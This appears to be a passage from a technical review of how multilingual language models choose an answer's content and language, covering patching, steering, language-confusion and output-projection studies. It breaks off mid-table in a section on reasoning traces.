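A model can give different answers in different languages and still be correct in each. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) repeatedly asked four models released in 2025 (Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and Llama 4 Maverick) for facts in six languages. He measured how far the distribution of answers shifted with the language, on a scale where 0 means no shift. The shift was 0.13 for capitals but 0.41 for occupations, since many people have had more than one. Similarly, if a person has two nationalities, a model may give one in English and the other in Bulgarian.

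Manev then tried two ways to make Gemma 3, the only model in this part of the study, answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One steered the model with vectors made from pairs of answers it preferred in the two languages. The other instructed it to take the perspective of a person from the relevant country. Both worked on the facts where its answers differed between languages. In one comparison, the distance between the English and German answers fell from 0.52 to 0.44 with steering and to 0.40 with the instruction.

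Steering did more damage elsewhere. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector worsened the answers for 182 ordinary subjects and improved them for 36. It hardly affected answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday culture, whereas the instruction raised the share of answers typical of the target country from 33 to 86 per cent.

Manev concludes that inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selection, in which the model has learned both answers and the language of the prompt helps determine which one it gives. This is plausible for occupations and nationalities, since a person can have more than one. It explains less about the Ottawa example, because Canada has only one capital, and the experiment was not designed to correct errors.

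### From repair to fault

It is tempting to infer that if a change to the last layers repairs an answer, the last layers were at fault. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that the model scores Ottawa against Toronto, and that a positive lead means Ottawa is ahead:

| | English question | Chinese question |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa's lead after the middle layers | 3 | 1 |
| Change in the last layers | −2 | −2 |
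| Ottawa's final lead | 1 | −1 |

The model retrieves Ottawa more weakly when the question is in Chinese, and the last layers then do exactly the same thing in both languages. Skipping those layers would correct the Chinese answer, but so would strengthening retrieval by two points. We therefore can't infer where the languages diverged from the fact that either fix works.

Repairs at the input also work. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on KLAR. Across pairs of languages, consistency correlated at above 0.7 with the ability to translate the subject of a fact, such as Canada, and at above 0.5 with the ability to translate the answer. Adding the subject's English name to the prompt improved both accuracy and consistency, most clearly in models trained mainly on English. This suggests that models get many questions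 wrong because they don't properly connect a name like 加拿大 with what they know about Canada. But a stronger cue in the prompt could also compensate for a weakness in the last layers.

The best layer for a repair may also depend on where the relevant information is easy to read. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) studied a related task, in which models judge whether a statement is true, and corrected the hidden states for other languages by moving them towards the English ones. Only two of the 56 best single-layer corrections were in the first 30 per cent of the network, where truth was harder to read from the hidden states with a probe. A fault in those early layers could still be easier to correct in later ones.

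The translation vector is better evidence for a late language problem than the linear shortcut is, because it raised accuracy in all five non-English languages but slightly lowered it in English, where that problem should not occur. The ambiguity of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean prompts still weakens this evidence. Repeating the experiment with KLAR's complete questions would remove the ambiguity.

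### Names that look alike

"Ottawa" has the same spelling in English, French and Spanish, so a model that retrieves the English name can write it in a French answer without translating it. In Chinese, the model has to produce 渥太华. Answers that need no translation make the output stage look more reliable than it is.

This matters for KLAR, because relations whose answers are proper names supply 55 per cent of its facts. Von Rad and colleagues found that consistency training helped less on these relations than on the others, and that these relations accounted for 76 per cent of the new errors in French and 73 per cent in Spanish. The researchers suspect the cause is their training data, which came from Wikidata. That database often gives the English form of a name when nobody has entered a local one, so the training may have rewarded the model for leaving names in English.

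Names also affect how well a model understands the question. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models of roughly 30 to 235 billion parameters on local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages. After they adjusted for the models' reading ability in each language, accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question used the same script as the fact's original language. Sharing a language or a language family made no significant further difference.

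They then began the model's written reasoning with the key name from the question, spelled as in the fact's original language. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 points when they matched. The gain is small compared with the gap, but the added name doesn't supply the answer, so the gain suggests that models sometimes fail to recognise a name they know in another script. Bandarkar and colleagues add that rare names may have no agreed spelling in a second script, so the names in some translated questions may be hard for anyone to identify.

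Comparing Spanish with Chinese on questions about names therefore mixes the effects of language and script, at both the input and the output. *Paths Not Taken* has less of this problem at the output, because many of its answers are colours, religions or classes of animal, for which Spanish usually has its own word. Even there, late losses made up only 36 per cent of the Spanish errors.

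## When does a model settle what to say and in which language?

OLMo-2 ranked "London" far above "Londres" for a question in Spanish, so it had the right city but in the wrong language. A model selects an answer's content and its language separately, and may do so at different layers. Qian and Scherrer used activation patching to find where in Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers each selection happens.

### One sentence, two directions

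The experiment needs the same content in different languages. Qian and Scherrer took sentences that exist in many languages and kept those that Gemma translates well in one direction and badly in another, according to an automatic quality score. For example, Gemma might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Each prompt contains five example translations and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers copied the hidden state at that colon from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

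The edit applied only while the model was choosing its first output token. Every later token came from unedited steps, so if the whole translation changes language, that one edit caused it.

At each layer they compared a matched donor, taken from the good run on the same sentence, with three controls. The first was a shuffled donor from another sentence, and the second was the mean of all the good runs. For the third, they added the mean difference between good and bad runs to the bad run's own state.

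The study covers 22 pairs of translation directions. In seven of them, both directions have the same target language, such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English. A patch can't change the output language in these pairs, so any improvement has to come from content. In the other 15, the target languages differ, and a patch can switch the output from one to the other.

### English first, then content

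In six pairs, the good direction translates into English and the bad one into another language. The table shows how much each donor raised the output's overlap with the correct English translation, on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Donor | Patch at layer 15 | Patch at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, no donor gained as much as 2 points. At layer 16, all four donors worked about equally well, so the switch doesn't depend on the sentence, and a push in a single direction is enough. Depending on the pair, 68 to 94 per cent of the outputs ended up in English. A state from the wrong sentence brings the output closer to the right translation because the later layers still have access to the source sentence in the prompt, and the patch changed only the language they translated it into.

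Content begins to matter one layer later. In the seven pairs with a shared target language, a matched donor at layer 17 improved the translation by 1.8 points, while a shuffled one worsened it by 2.4. At layer 16, the difference between the two was only 0.4 points.

The improvement is small, probably because the edit affects only the first token. "Content" in this experiment mainly means how the translation begins. The mean donor represents no particular sentence, yet it still gained 36 points at layer 32 in the six pairs that switch to English. Most of each translation must therefore come from the later steps, when the model uses the source sentence directly.

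When the good direction ended in a language such as Chinese, Hindi or Russian, patches began to switch the output language later, mostly at layers 22 to 24, and they worked less often. A patch from a Chinese run moved at most 44 per cent of Khmer translations into Chinese. Patching did very little between closely related languages. It moved at most 12 per cent of outputs (about 18 sentences) from Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, to Swedish, and 8 per cent (about 12 sentences) from Ukrainian to Russian. These are too few to tell precisely at which layer the switch begins.

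Applying the logit lens to unpatched runs gives independent evidence that the model settles on the output language late. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5 to 10 per cent of the probability up to layer 23, then 38 per cent at layer 24 and 97 per cent at layer 33.

Qian and Scherrer call the signal at layer 16 a default to English, but the patches alone don't establish that. If every run carried the same English signal at that layer, copying it from one run to another would change nothing. Runs that will end in English must already differ there from runs that will end in Chinese, possibly because the model settles on English sooner than on other languages. The lens does show English function words, such as articles and prepositions, peaking at 47 per cent in the middle of translations into Nynorsk. But the source sentences were in English, so some of those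 words may just repeat the source.

### What the reading test adds

The researchers repeated the patching on 943 Belebele questions that Gemma had answered wrongly in one language and correctly in another. Gemma answers with a letter, so this test can show that content transfers but not that the language switches. Because of how the questions were chosen, accuracy should be 0 per cent in the weaker language and 100 per cent in the stronger one. It was 10 and 87 per cent when the patching code ran the model, probably because that code's arithmetic differs slightly from that of the program used to select the questions.

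At the last layers, matched patches raised accuracy from 10 to 87 per cent, exactly the score of the donor runs. This is almost inevitable, since the state already contains the chosen letter by then. The informative change is the rise from 22 per cent with matched patches at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. Shuffled donors never gave more than about 27 per cent, which is near chance for four options. This is still above the 10 per cent baseline, which was low because the researchers had picked questions that the model got wrong.

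The state at layer 17 may also already contain the answer letter. Ravisankar and colleagues controlled for this by using donors from unrelated questions with the same correct letter. A shuffled donor has the right letter only about a quarter of the time, so it can't separate the effect of the letter from that of understanding the question. The test does show that by layer 17 of a successful run, the answer is largely settled, in a form that later layers can use when the prompt is in another language.

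Ravisankar and colleagues patched only from English, but here 373 of the 943 donors were in English and the rest were in Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Swedish. At layer 17, 71 per cent of all donors worked. Even if every English donor was among them, at least 52 per cent of the others must have worked too. A successful run therefore doesn't need to be in English to repair a failed one.

### Other models and other tasks

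Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two larger models. The target-language row comes from the Nynorsk–Swedish and Ukrainian–Russian pairs.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy, unpatched | 10% | 2% | 2% |
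| Reading accuracy, matched donor | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| Reading accuracy, shuffled donor | 27% | 25% | 23% |

In Llama the steps are less sharp. The switch to English builds up from layer 10 to layer 13, and by the time it is complete, the matched donor already outperforms the shuffled one by 0.7 points, out of a total effect of 46.6. In Qwen that early advantage is 0.95 points, which is not statistically significant but is no smaller than Llama's. Because the two stages are one layer apart in every model, the safest reading is that English becomes effective no later than content, and that both come well before the choice between related languages.

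In word translation with Llama-2-7B, Dumas and colleagues also found that the output language changed at earlier layers than the concept. Their donor prompts asked for Italian, a well-resourced language in Latin script, so this early switch is compatible with the later results for Chinese and Russian.

Factual recall adds another step, working out the relation, such as "capital of". Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched the last position in two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM. The relation reached that position first, the output language second and the answer last. At some layers, when a state from an English question about the capital of France was placed in a question in another language about Germany, the model named the German capital in English. The state contained the relation and the language but not yet the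 answer. The language also precedes the answer in word translation, though Fierro and colleagues present the order in factual recall as a contrast with it. A translation prompt has no relation to work out apart from the translating itself. All the states patched in the factual experiment came from English prompts, so it can't show when a model settles on Korean or Arabic.

### A switch without clean features

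A sparse autoencoder might show which features make up the English signal. Qian and Scherrer measured how much of the mean difference they could rebuild from the autoencoder's 50 most relevant features. The share was 80 per cent at layer 13, 48 per cent at layer 15, 54 per cent at layer 16 and 76 per cent at layer 17. So the direction is hardest to express in features at the layers where it switches the language. With 100 features, the share at layer 15 rose only to 54 per cent.

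They then steered the model with a few hand-checked features per layer, adding English features, removing those of the other language, or doing both. At most 5 per cent of the outputs were in English, the same as without any intervention. Replacing the whole state at the same layer with a donor state produced English in 76 to 97 per cent of outputs.

The choice between sister languages shows the opposite pattern. The distinction is clear at layers 24 and 25, but changing it there has almost no effect on the output. Fifty features at these layers reconstruct 91 to 95 per cent of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish runs or between Ukrainian and Russian runs. Steering with those features had no measurable effect on the output language, and patching from a matched donor switched the language of only 6 to 7 per cent of outputs, compared with 0 to 3 per cent without a patch.

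The design may account for some of this. Norwegian and Swedish share many common words, including "han" for "he", so the first token often doesn't commit the model to either language. Even if the patch produces a Swedish first word, the prompt's request for Nynorsk and its five Nynorsk examples can switch the next words back to Nynorsk. The information that determines which of the two languages the model uses may be at those earlier positions in the prompt, where the researchers did not intervene.

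The failure to find English features also depends on the autoencoder, since a different one might contain a feature that this one lacks. Feature steering failed on Qwen as well, but the autoencoder there reconstructs the model's states too poorly for that failure to be strong evidence. The researchers didn't run the test on Llama for the same reason.

Another experiment with the features supports the order of the stages. The researchers kept only the features in each good state that were active for at least 90 per cent of sentences, which removed the sentence-specific ones. The stripped state worked 4.6 points better than the full state at layer 16, but 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing an equal amount of randomly chosen features gave worse results at each of these layers, so the loss from layer 17 onwards comes from the particular features removed.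 Sentence-specific content therefore starts to help at the same point where the patching experiments had placed it.

### Pushing towards English and away from it

A stronger test of a default is to remove the language signal and see what the model writes. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did this in Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are smaller than most models in this debate. From 20,000 sentence pairs, Srivastav derived for each layer a direction $d$ that best separates English from Chinese states. Removing the signal means

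$$h' = h - \big((h - \mu) \cdot d\big)\, d$$

where $\mu$ is the average state over both languages. The edit moves the state to the midpoint between English and Chinese along $d$ and leaves everything else as it was.

A model with no default should not favour any language at that midpoint. When Srivastav made the edit at the last layer of Qwen during Chinese conversations, the share of Chinese characters in the replies fell from 89 to 18 per cent, and the replies shifted strongly to English. In Llama the share fell from 93 to 26 per cent. This is better evidence for an English default than the patches, but the midpoint comes from United Nations documents and may not be neutral for chat replies. Also, only the output projection follows the last layer, so the result may show only that English tokens rank higher when the scores are close, not that earlier layers favour English. Removing the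 signal in Qwen's early and middle layers left the replies in Chinese, presumably because later layers recovered the language from the prompt.

Srivastav also pushed states along $d$ in each direction, by multiples of the average distance between the two languages. In Qwen, pushing towards Chinese had little effect in the early layers, and at layer 12 a push of three times that distance still left a sample reply in English. Pushing at layers 17 to 23 did switch the output to Chinese, with 95 per cent Chinese characters in one setting. Pushing from Chinese to English did not have this difficulty in the middle layers. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed the language. In one comparison at layer 18, the output was 2.7 per cent Chinese with a random vector and 99.4 per cent with the push along $d$.

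Srivastav concludes that steering towards English is easier than steering away from it in both models. The evidence is clearest for Chinese in Qwen, whereas steering Llama towards Chinese worked in both early and late layers. The measure is also biased towards English, because it counts any reply without Chinese characters as successful steering away from Chinese, even nonsense in Latin letters.

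Srivastav reports that steering preserves meaning, but in one of the examples it changed the answer as well as the language. Given a Chinese text about Bob Dylan's Nobel Prize, unsteered Qwen replied in Chinese that he had won it in 2016. When steered towards English at layer 18, it replied in fluent English that he had never received it.

A default to English doesn't fully explain the output language of larger models either. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found that largely separate sets of attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions in each layer, handle the target language and preserve the sentence's meaning. When they switched off the top 1 per cent of language heads in Gemma-3-12B, translations into English stayed in English. Translations into other languages lost the target language and mixed several languages within a sentence,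 rather than turning into plain English. In Gemma-3-4B, the two strongest language heads for translation from English to French are in layers 17 and 24, close to the layers where patches from English and from other languages take effect.

### When the choice goes wrong

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) coined the term "language confusion" for replies in a language the user didn't want. The wrong language can affect the whole reply, single lines or single words. They gave 12 models prompts in 15 languages and measured the share of replies with every line in the right language. Llama 3 70B scored 46 per cent overall, with 98 per cent in Spanish, 8 in Chinese and 0 in Korean. Llama 3.1 70B, its successor of the same size, scored 99 per cent, as did GPT-4 Turbo. When an English instruction asked for a reply in another language,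 Llama 3.1 fell to 81 per cent, and the best model on the same task reached 95.

In these failures, the model answers in the wrong language, but the content can still be entirely correct, as when it gives the right answer to a Korean question in English.

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, studied the point at which Llama-3-8B switches to the wrong language. They replaced the first token in the wrong language with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced, then let the original model continue. The share of replies entirely in the right language rose from 36.5 to 68.9 per cent. One token can therefore determine the language of much of what follows, which helps to explain why a single patch at the first output token could turn a whole translation into English.

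Using the tuned lens, Nie and colleagues found that English tokens led through the middle layers whether or not the reply came out in the wrong language. The target language overtook English in the last few layers only in successful replies. The two kinds of reply therefore look alike until late in the network. This similarity is more informative than the difference at the last layer, where a model about to write an English word must favour English.

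An intervention gives better evidence of a cause. The researchers compared the original model with its multilingually tuned version to find 100 neurons that contributed to the wrong token much more in the original. Most of the neurons that mattered for the wrong token were in the last layers. Setting these 100 to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 36 to 78 per cent, averaged over 14 languages, while accuracy on a test of logical inference fell only from 46.4 to 44.9 per cent. Setting to zero the 100 neurons that most often seemed important had no effect, so the improvement depends on which neurons are chosen.

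### What a late choice means for the two accounts

The translation-barrier account requires a stretch of the network in which a model has the content but hasn't yet put it into the target language. Gemma has one, since content takes effect at layer 17 and a specific target language such as Russian only around layer 24, which leaves about ten layers to produce the words. An answer could be lost there, but Qian and Scherrer didn't show that their failed translations were. The pairs that end in English are evidence against this. Gemma translates the same sentence into English well from Hindi but badly from Kashmiri, so it can write the English, and the main difficulty must be in reading the Kashmiri.

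The English signal at layer 16 supports the pivot account less than it seems to. One direction, identical for every sentence, is enough to switch the language, but such a constant signal can't by itself replace April with September or one city with another. Distortion would have to come from how particular content combines with a state that already leans towards English. To test that, researchers could push failing runs away from English at layer 16 and have speakers judge whether the meaning and the language improve. The reply about Dylan shows why the two need separate scores.

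## Is the loss in the final projection or in the layers before it?

In Gemma-3-4B, the choice of a specific target language takes effect around layer 24 of 34, well before the output projection. But the projection could still cause errors of its own. The strictest form of the claim that models lose answers at output is that the last hidden state is good but the output matrix ranks the wrong token first.

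Let $h$ be the last hidden state, after the final normalisation, and let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the rows of the output matrix for two tokens. Each token's logit is the dot product of its row with $h$, so the lead of token $a$ over token $b$ is

$$h \cdot u_a - h \cdot u_b = h \cdot (u_a - u_b)$$

The softmax preserves the order of the logits, so $a$ ranks above $b$ exactly when this margin is positive. If the wrong token ranks higher, the cause is either $h$, which the layers compute for each token, or the rows, which are fixed after training.

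### The same error from two causes

Suppose the first coordinate of each vector stands for the concept "flower" and the second for the target language. The English token has the row (1, 0).

| Case | Last hidden state | Target token's row | English logit | Target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | (2, 0.5) | (0.9, 1) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Weak language signal | (2, 0.1) | (0.9, 1) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
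| Damaged row | (2, 0.5) | (0.6, 1) | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The model writes "flower" in both the second and third cases, but the fault is in the layers in the second and in the projection in the third. We can locate it only because we know from the first case what the state and the row should be, and nobody has that information for a real model. A successful repair doesn't show which part is faulty either. With the damaged row, raising the state's language coordinate to 0.9 lifts the target logit to 2.1, so a change to the layers would compensate for a fault in the projection.

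Srivastav produced something close to the second case by removing the language signal after Qwen3.5-2B's last layer, which turned most Chinese replies into English. At the same layer, shifting the state toward Chinese by half the average distance between the two languages was enough to make replies to English prompts 98 per cent Chinese. The language part of the last state can therefore determine the output language by itself. But these edits were artificial, and they don't show how often ordinary errors arise this way.

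Small errors matter most when the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities. Marchisio and colleagues counted the tokens the model was sampling from at each step in 15 Chinese replies. The average was 3.56 where a reply slipped into English and 1.61 elsewhere. At the points where replies slipped, a small error in either the final hidden state or a row of the output projection could change which token was chosen.

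### What the earlier experiments tested

Nearly all the evidence for a loss at output concerns the last layers, either alone or together with the projection. In their word-translation study, Bafna, Li and colleagues attributed most failures to translation, and they used the same output matrix to read every layer. If the right concept ranks first at one layer and a wrong word ranks first at the end, the hidden state must have changed in between. But the right concept usually appeared as a word in English or another well-resourced language. If the output matrix's row for the correct Marathi word were damaged, that word would rank low at every layer, and the results would look much the same.

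The repairs also acted on the layers before the final projection. The linear shortcut and the translation vector in factual recall both changed the hidden state, as did switching off neurons in Llama-3-8B to prevent replies in the wrong language. With the hidden state changed, the same output matrix ranked the right token first. This is evidence against severe damage to the matrix rows for those tokens, though they could still have milder damage that a stronger hidden state can overcome.

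### Reading the same state twice

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, come closest to reading out the last hidden state separately in real multilingual models. They had Qwen3-8B translate sentences whose reference translations contain no Latin letters, and looked at the steps where a token in the wrong language was among the candidates for sampling. That token ranked first 56.7 per cent of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99.3 per cent of the time, although it wasn't necessarily the right word.

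They suspected that the lengths of the rows were partly responsible, because a logit is also

$$h \cdot u_a = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert u_a \rVert \cos(h, u_a)$$

The length of $h$ is the same for every token, so if two rows are at the same small angle to $h$, the longer row gives its token the higher logit. The table shows the percentage of each script's tokens whose rows are among the longest 5 per cent in the vocabulary. If row length were unrelated to script, every figure would be about 5.

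| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6% | 10.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5.5% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.0% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues label the last column "low-resource", but it includes scripts such as Korean and Cyrillic, while Swahili falls under Latin. Row length also doesn't simply follow the amount of training text, since Chinese and Japanese tokens rarely have long rows in Gemma or GPT-OSS.

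A long row isn't necessarily a fault. In the worked example, the target token wins the first case only because its row is longer. Dividing each logit by the length of its row would leave English ahead, 2.0 to 1.7. Zhang and colleagues say that length explains only some of the errors. For example, it can't explain why Qwen mixes up English and Chinese, because both have long rows in Qwen.

The researchers therefore trained a small network, the gate, to read the last hidden state and predict which scripts the next token may use. To get its training targets, they divided the logits by row length and took the model's top candidates. The gate blocks Chinese, Japanese or Latin tokens where it predicts they don't belong, without changing the model's weights. A second version used the original logits for its targets.

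| Translations with stray characters | No gate | Gate from original logits | Gate from length-adjusted logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Latin | 12.1% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese or Japanese | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Latin | 8.4% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese or Japanese | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

In many of these cases, the last state contained usable information about the right script, but the output matrix still gave a substantial probability to a token in another script. This is the best available evidence for the strict claim, but it concerns the choice of script, not the choice of word. The gate hardly changed the translations' overlap with the references, and Qwen3-8B scored 12.1 with and without it.

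Part of the improvement also comes from the gate avoiding Latin letters even where they belong. On sentences whose translations should contain them, the gate cut the share of Qwen3-8B's outputs with Latin letters from 46 to 26 per cent, compared with 38 per cent of the references. The gate could also work by detecting a weak signal. In the worked example, it could learn to respond to a language coordinate of 0.1, though the layers should have supplied 0.5. Its success therefore doesn't prove that the layers supplied a strong enough language signal.

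### How training can damage the rows of rare tokens

Tokens of low-resource languages are rare in the training text, and training treats rare tokens badly. At every position in the text, the loss rewards the right token and penalises all the others. For a token $r$, the resulting change to its row is proportional to

$$\sum_{i:\, y_i = r} (1 - p_i)\, h_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\, y_i \neq r} p_i\, h_i$$

where $y_i$ is the right token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to $r$ there. The first sum pulls the row towards the states that should produce $r$. The second pushes it away from all other states.

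Each push is tiny, but there are many of them. Suppose $r$ is the correct token at one position in 100,000, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every other position. The single pull then has a weight of almost 1, and the weights of the pushes also add up to almost 1. The pushes come from every kind of text, most of it unrelated to what $r$ means. They move all rare tokens in much the same direction, so the rows of those tokens become more similar.

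Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested this on a six-layer model trained on English text. They isolated the gradients that come from positions where a common token is the right answer. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with these gradients as without them. Their method weakens these gradients according to how rarely a token has appeared in recent training. It reduced perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, while overall perplexity stayed at 15.5. The number of different rare tokens in the model's generated text rose from 91 to 345.

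In *Stop Jostling*, Turumtaev (2025) applied the idea to low-resource languages with a simpler method. If a token's logit is already more than a set margin below the correct token's, training ignores that token at that position, so its row receives no gradient from it. Turumtaev also kept the optimiser's records separately for each row, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, carries over part of its past updates and can keep changing a row after its gradients have stopped.

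Turumtaev's model predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. It has 800,000 parameters, about 5,000 times fewer than the smallest models in most of the multilingual experiments. To create an artificial low-resource language, Turumtaev took 2 per cent of the training sentences and replaced each of the 65 characters with a duplicate that has its own token. The table shows how often the model predicted the next character correctly. Models with a shared matrix use the same row for a token at input and at output.

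| Matrices | Training | Low-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Standard | 31.5% | 51.9% |
| Shared | Margin | 37.1% | 53.0% |
| Shared | Margin and separate records | 48.7% | 52.7% |
| Separate | Standard | 37.3% | 52.4% |
| Separate | Margin | 37.8% | 52.9% |

The gain with a shared matrix is large. In the best version, the rows for "A" and its duplicate were also each other's nearest neighbours, although the training data had no translations pairing the two. But the model assigned too much probability to tokens ignored during training, and low-resource perplexity rose from 10.7 to 19.9. Sharpening the probabilities afterwards lowered perplexity to 6.2.

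The last two lines matter most for the projection. With separate matrices, the output rows still receive all the pushes, yet removing the pushes added only half a point. In the shared version, the pushes may therefore do harm mainly by making the row a worse representation of the character in the input. That would make it largely a problem of understanding the input. Turumtaev also tried Yu and colleagues' remedy on this model, and low-resource accuracy fell to about 29 per cent, though he cautions that he didn't tune all the rival methods well.

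### Words that take several tokens

In the worked example, one token completes the word. A word of several tokens needs a forward pass for each, with a new hidden state and new competitors, and the margin has to be positive every time. If each token were right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a four-token word would be right 89 per cent of the time. The real loss may be smaller, because later tokens are often easy to guess from earlier ones. But the rest of the word can still be wrong after a correct first token, as when BLOOM confused Antarctica with South America in Chinese.

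The splitting can be severe. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, enlarged the vocabulary of a Liquid AI model from about 65,000 to 128,000 tokens. Thai text took 4.0 times as many tokens with the old vocabulary as with the new one, Vietnamese 2.6 times as many, and Hindi 2.4 times as many.

Some tokens hold only part of a character. Computers store a Thai or Hindi letter as three bytes, and a token may contain just the first two. That leaves 64 possible characters, so a model can predict the right token and still produce the wrong letter.

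Splitting words into fragments also makes more work for the layers. A fragment's row is shared by every word that contains it, so it can't be close to the meaning of any one of them. In the worked example, a fragment with the row (0.2, 1) would score 0.9, compared with 2.0 for the English word. To write the fragment, the last layers have to turn the concept into a hidden state that selects a piece of spelling. If they fail, the error is in the hidden state, even though the vocabulary made the task hard.

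### Training the rows and freezing the layers

If bad rows cause the errors, training the rows alone should correct them. Smith and colleagues did this as one step in enlarging the vocabulary. They copied the rows of 63,151 existing tokens and started each new row as the average of the rows for its pieces. Changing the vocabulary lowered the model's score by 5.8 points across their benchmarks. They then trained only the new rows, on 600 billion tokens of text, which recovered 4.8 of those points.

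So the rows matter a great deal, and the frozen layers could work with new rows. But this training repaired damage from the change of vocabulary rather than errors that the model made before it. The languages that the old vocabulary had split most made their largest gains later, when Smith and colleagues trained all the weights on another 400 billion tokens. Those languages seem to have needed better layers more than better rows, though the later stage also used a different mix of text.

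The model uses one matrix for both input and output, so the new rows changed how it processes input as well as how it produces output. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a similar first stage, with about 3 billion tokens of mostly Indian-language text, for a model whose input and output matrices are separate. That stage trains the new rows in both matrices at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the output projection either. Training only the output rows of a model with separate matrices, without changing its vocabulary, would show how many wrong answers better output rows can correct.

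### What the matrix can and cannot express

A further possibility is that no set of rows would be good enough, because the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions in the hidden state. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves a limit of this kind. Imagine a table of the true log probabilities, with a line for every context and a column for every token, and let $A$ be the corresponding matrix. If the hidden state has $d$ dimensions and

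$$d < \text{rank}(A) - 1$$

then the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however good its layers are.

That theorem concerns exact probabilities, but a model can get those wrong and still rank the right token first. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to rank the right token first in every context, for a vocabulary of any size. For example, if the rows are placed around a circle, each token has the highest score when the state points in the same direction as its row.

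Training may not produce such an arrangement. In the worked example, a third token with the row (0.95, 0.5), halfway between the other two, would always score the average of their logits and could never come first. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched for such tokens in 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found them in 13 of the translation models and none of the language models, and these were rare tokens, mostly noise. Every other token would come first for some state, but the search doesn't show that the layers ever produce that state.

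Adding languages doesn't seem to use up the space either. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, describe a space in which every representation consists of a concept part and a language part, as in the worked example. Fitting 7,000 languages into it takes as few as 30 dimensions beyond those for the concepts. Their proof covers distances between representations and doesn't directly show how an output matrix ranks tokens.

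The output matrix may do more harm during training than when the model answers. Corrections to the logits pass back through it to reach the layers, and the part that doesn't fit into the layers' smaller number of dimensions is lost. Godey and Artzi measured the lost part in several model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, at 95 to 99 per cent of the correction's length. More survives than one might expect from these figures, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles. If the lost part has 98 per cent of the length, the surviving part has about 20 per cent.

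Even so, the effect on learning was visible. Godey and Artzi trained models on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The models learned it easily when the vocabulary was small but failed at every learning rate tested when it had 131,072 symbols. Each symbol still appeared about 300 times, and the network could in principle have represented the solution.

Neither the experiment nor the measurements compared languages. If rare tokens in real languages are affected in the same way, the layers would receive poor corrections for Marathi words during training and learn to produce poor hidden states for them. Every test on the finished model would then locate the fault in the layers, even though the output matrix caused it.

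## When models reason in writing, which stage fails?

The studies of the last layers and the output projection follow an answer through single forward passes, but in a written reasoning trace, misreading one condition early on can make everything after it wrong. Kang and colleagues measured how much of the performance gap between languages arises when a model reads the question, how much while it reasons, and how much when it writes the final response. They mainly tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and four sizes of Qwen3, open models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, in ten languages. The problems came from three difficulty levels of Polymath and from the science questions in MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice exam.

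These models write their reasoning traces in English, so they have to switch from Swahili to English at the start of a problem and back to Swahili for the response.

### Supplying the English question

To remove failures of understanding, the researchers began the trace with the benchmark's own English version of the problem, introduced by the words "I understand the question as". The model continued from there. To remove failures in the final response, they read the answer from the trace instead. They had no direct way to correct the reasoning, so they attributed to it whatever gap remained. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the easiest tier of Polymath:

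| Condition | Accuracy |
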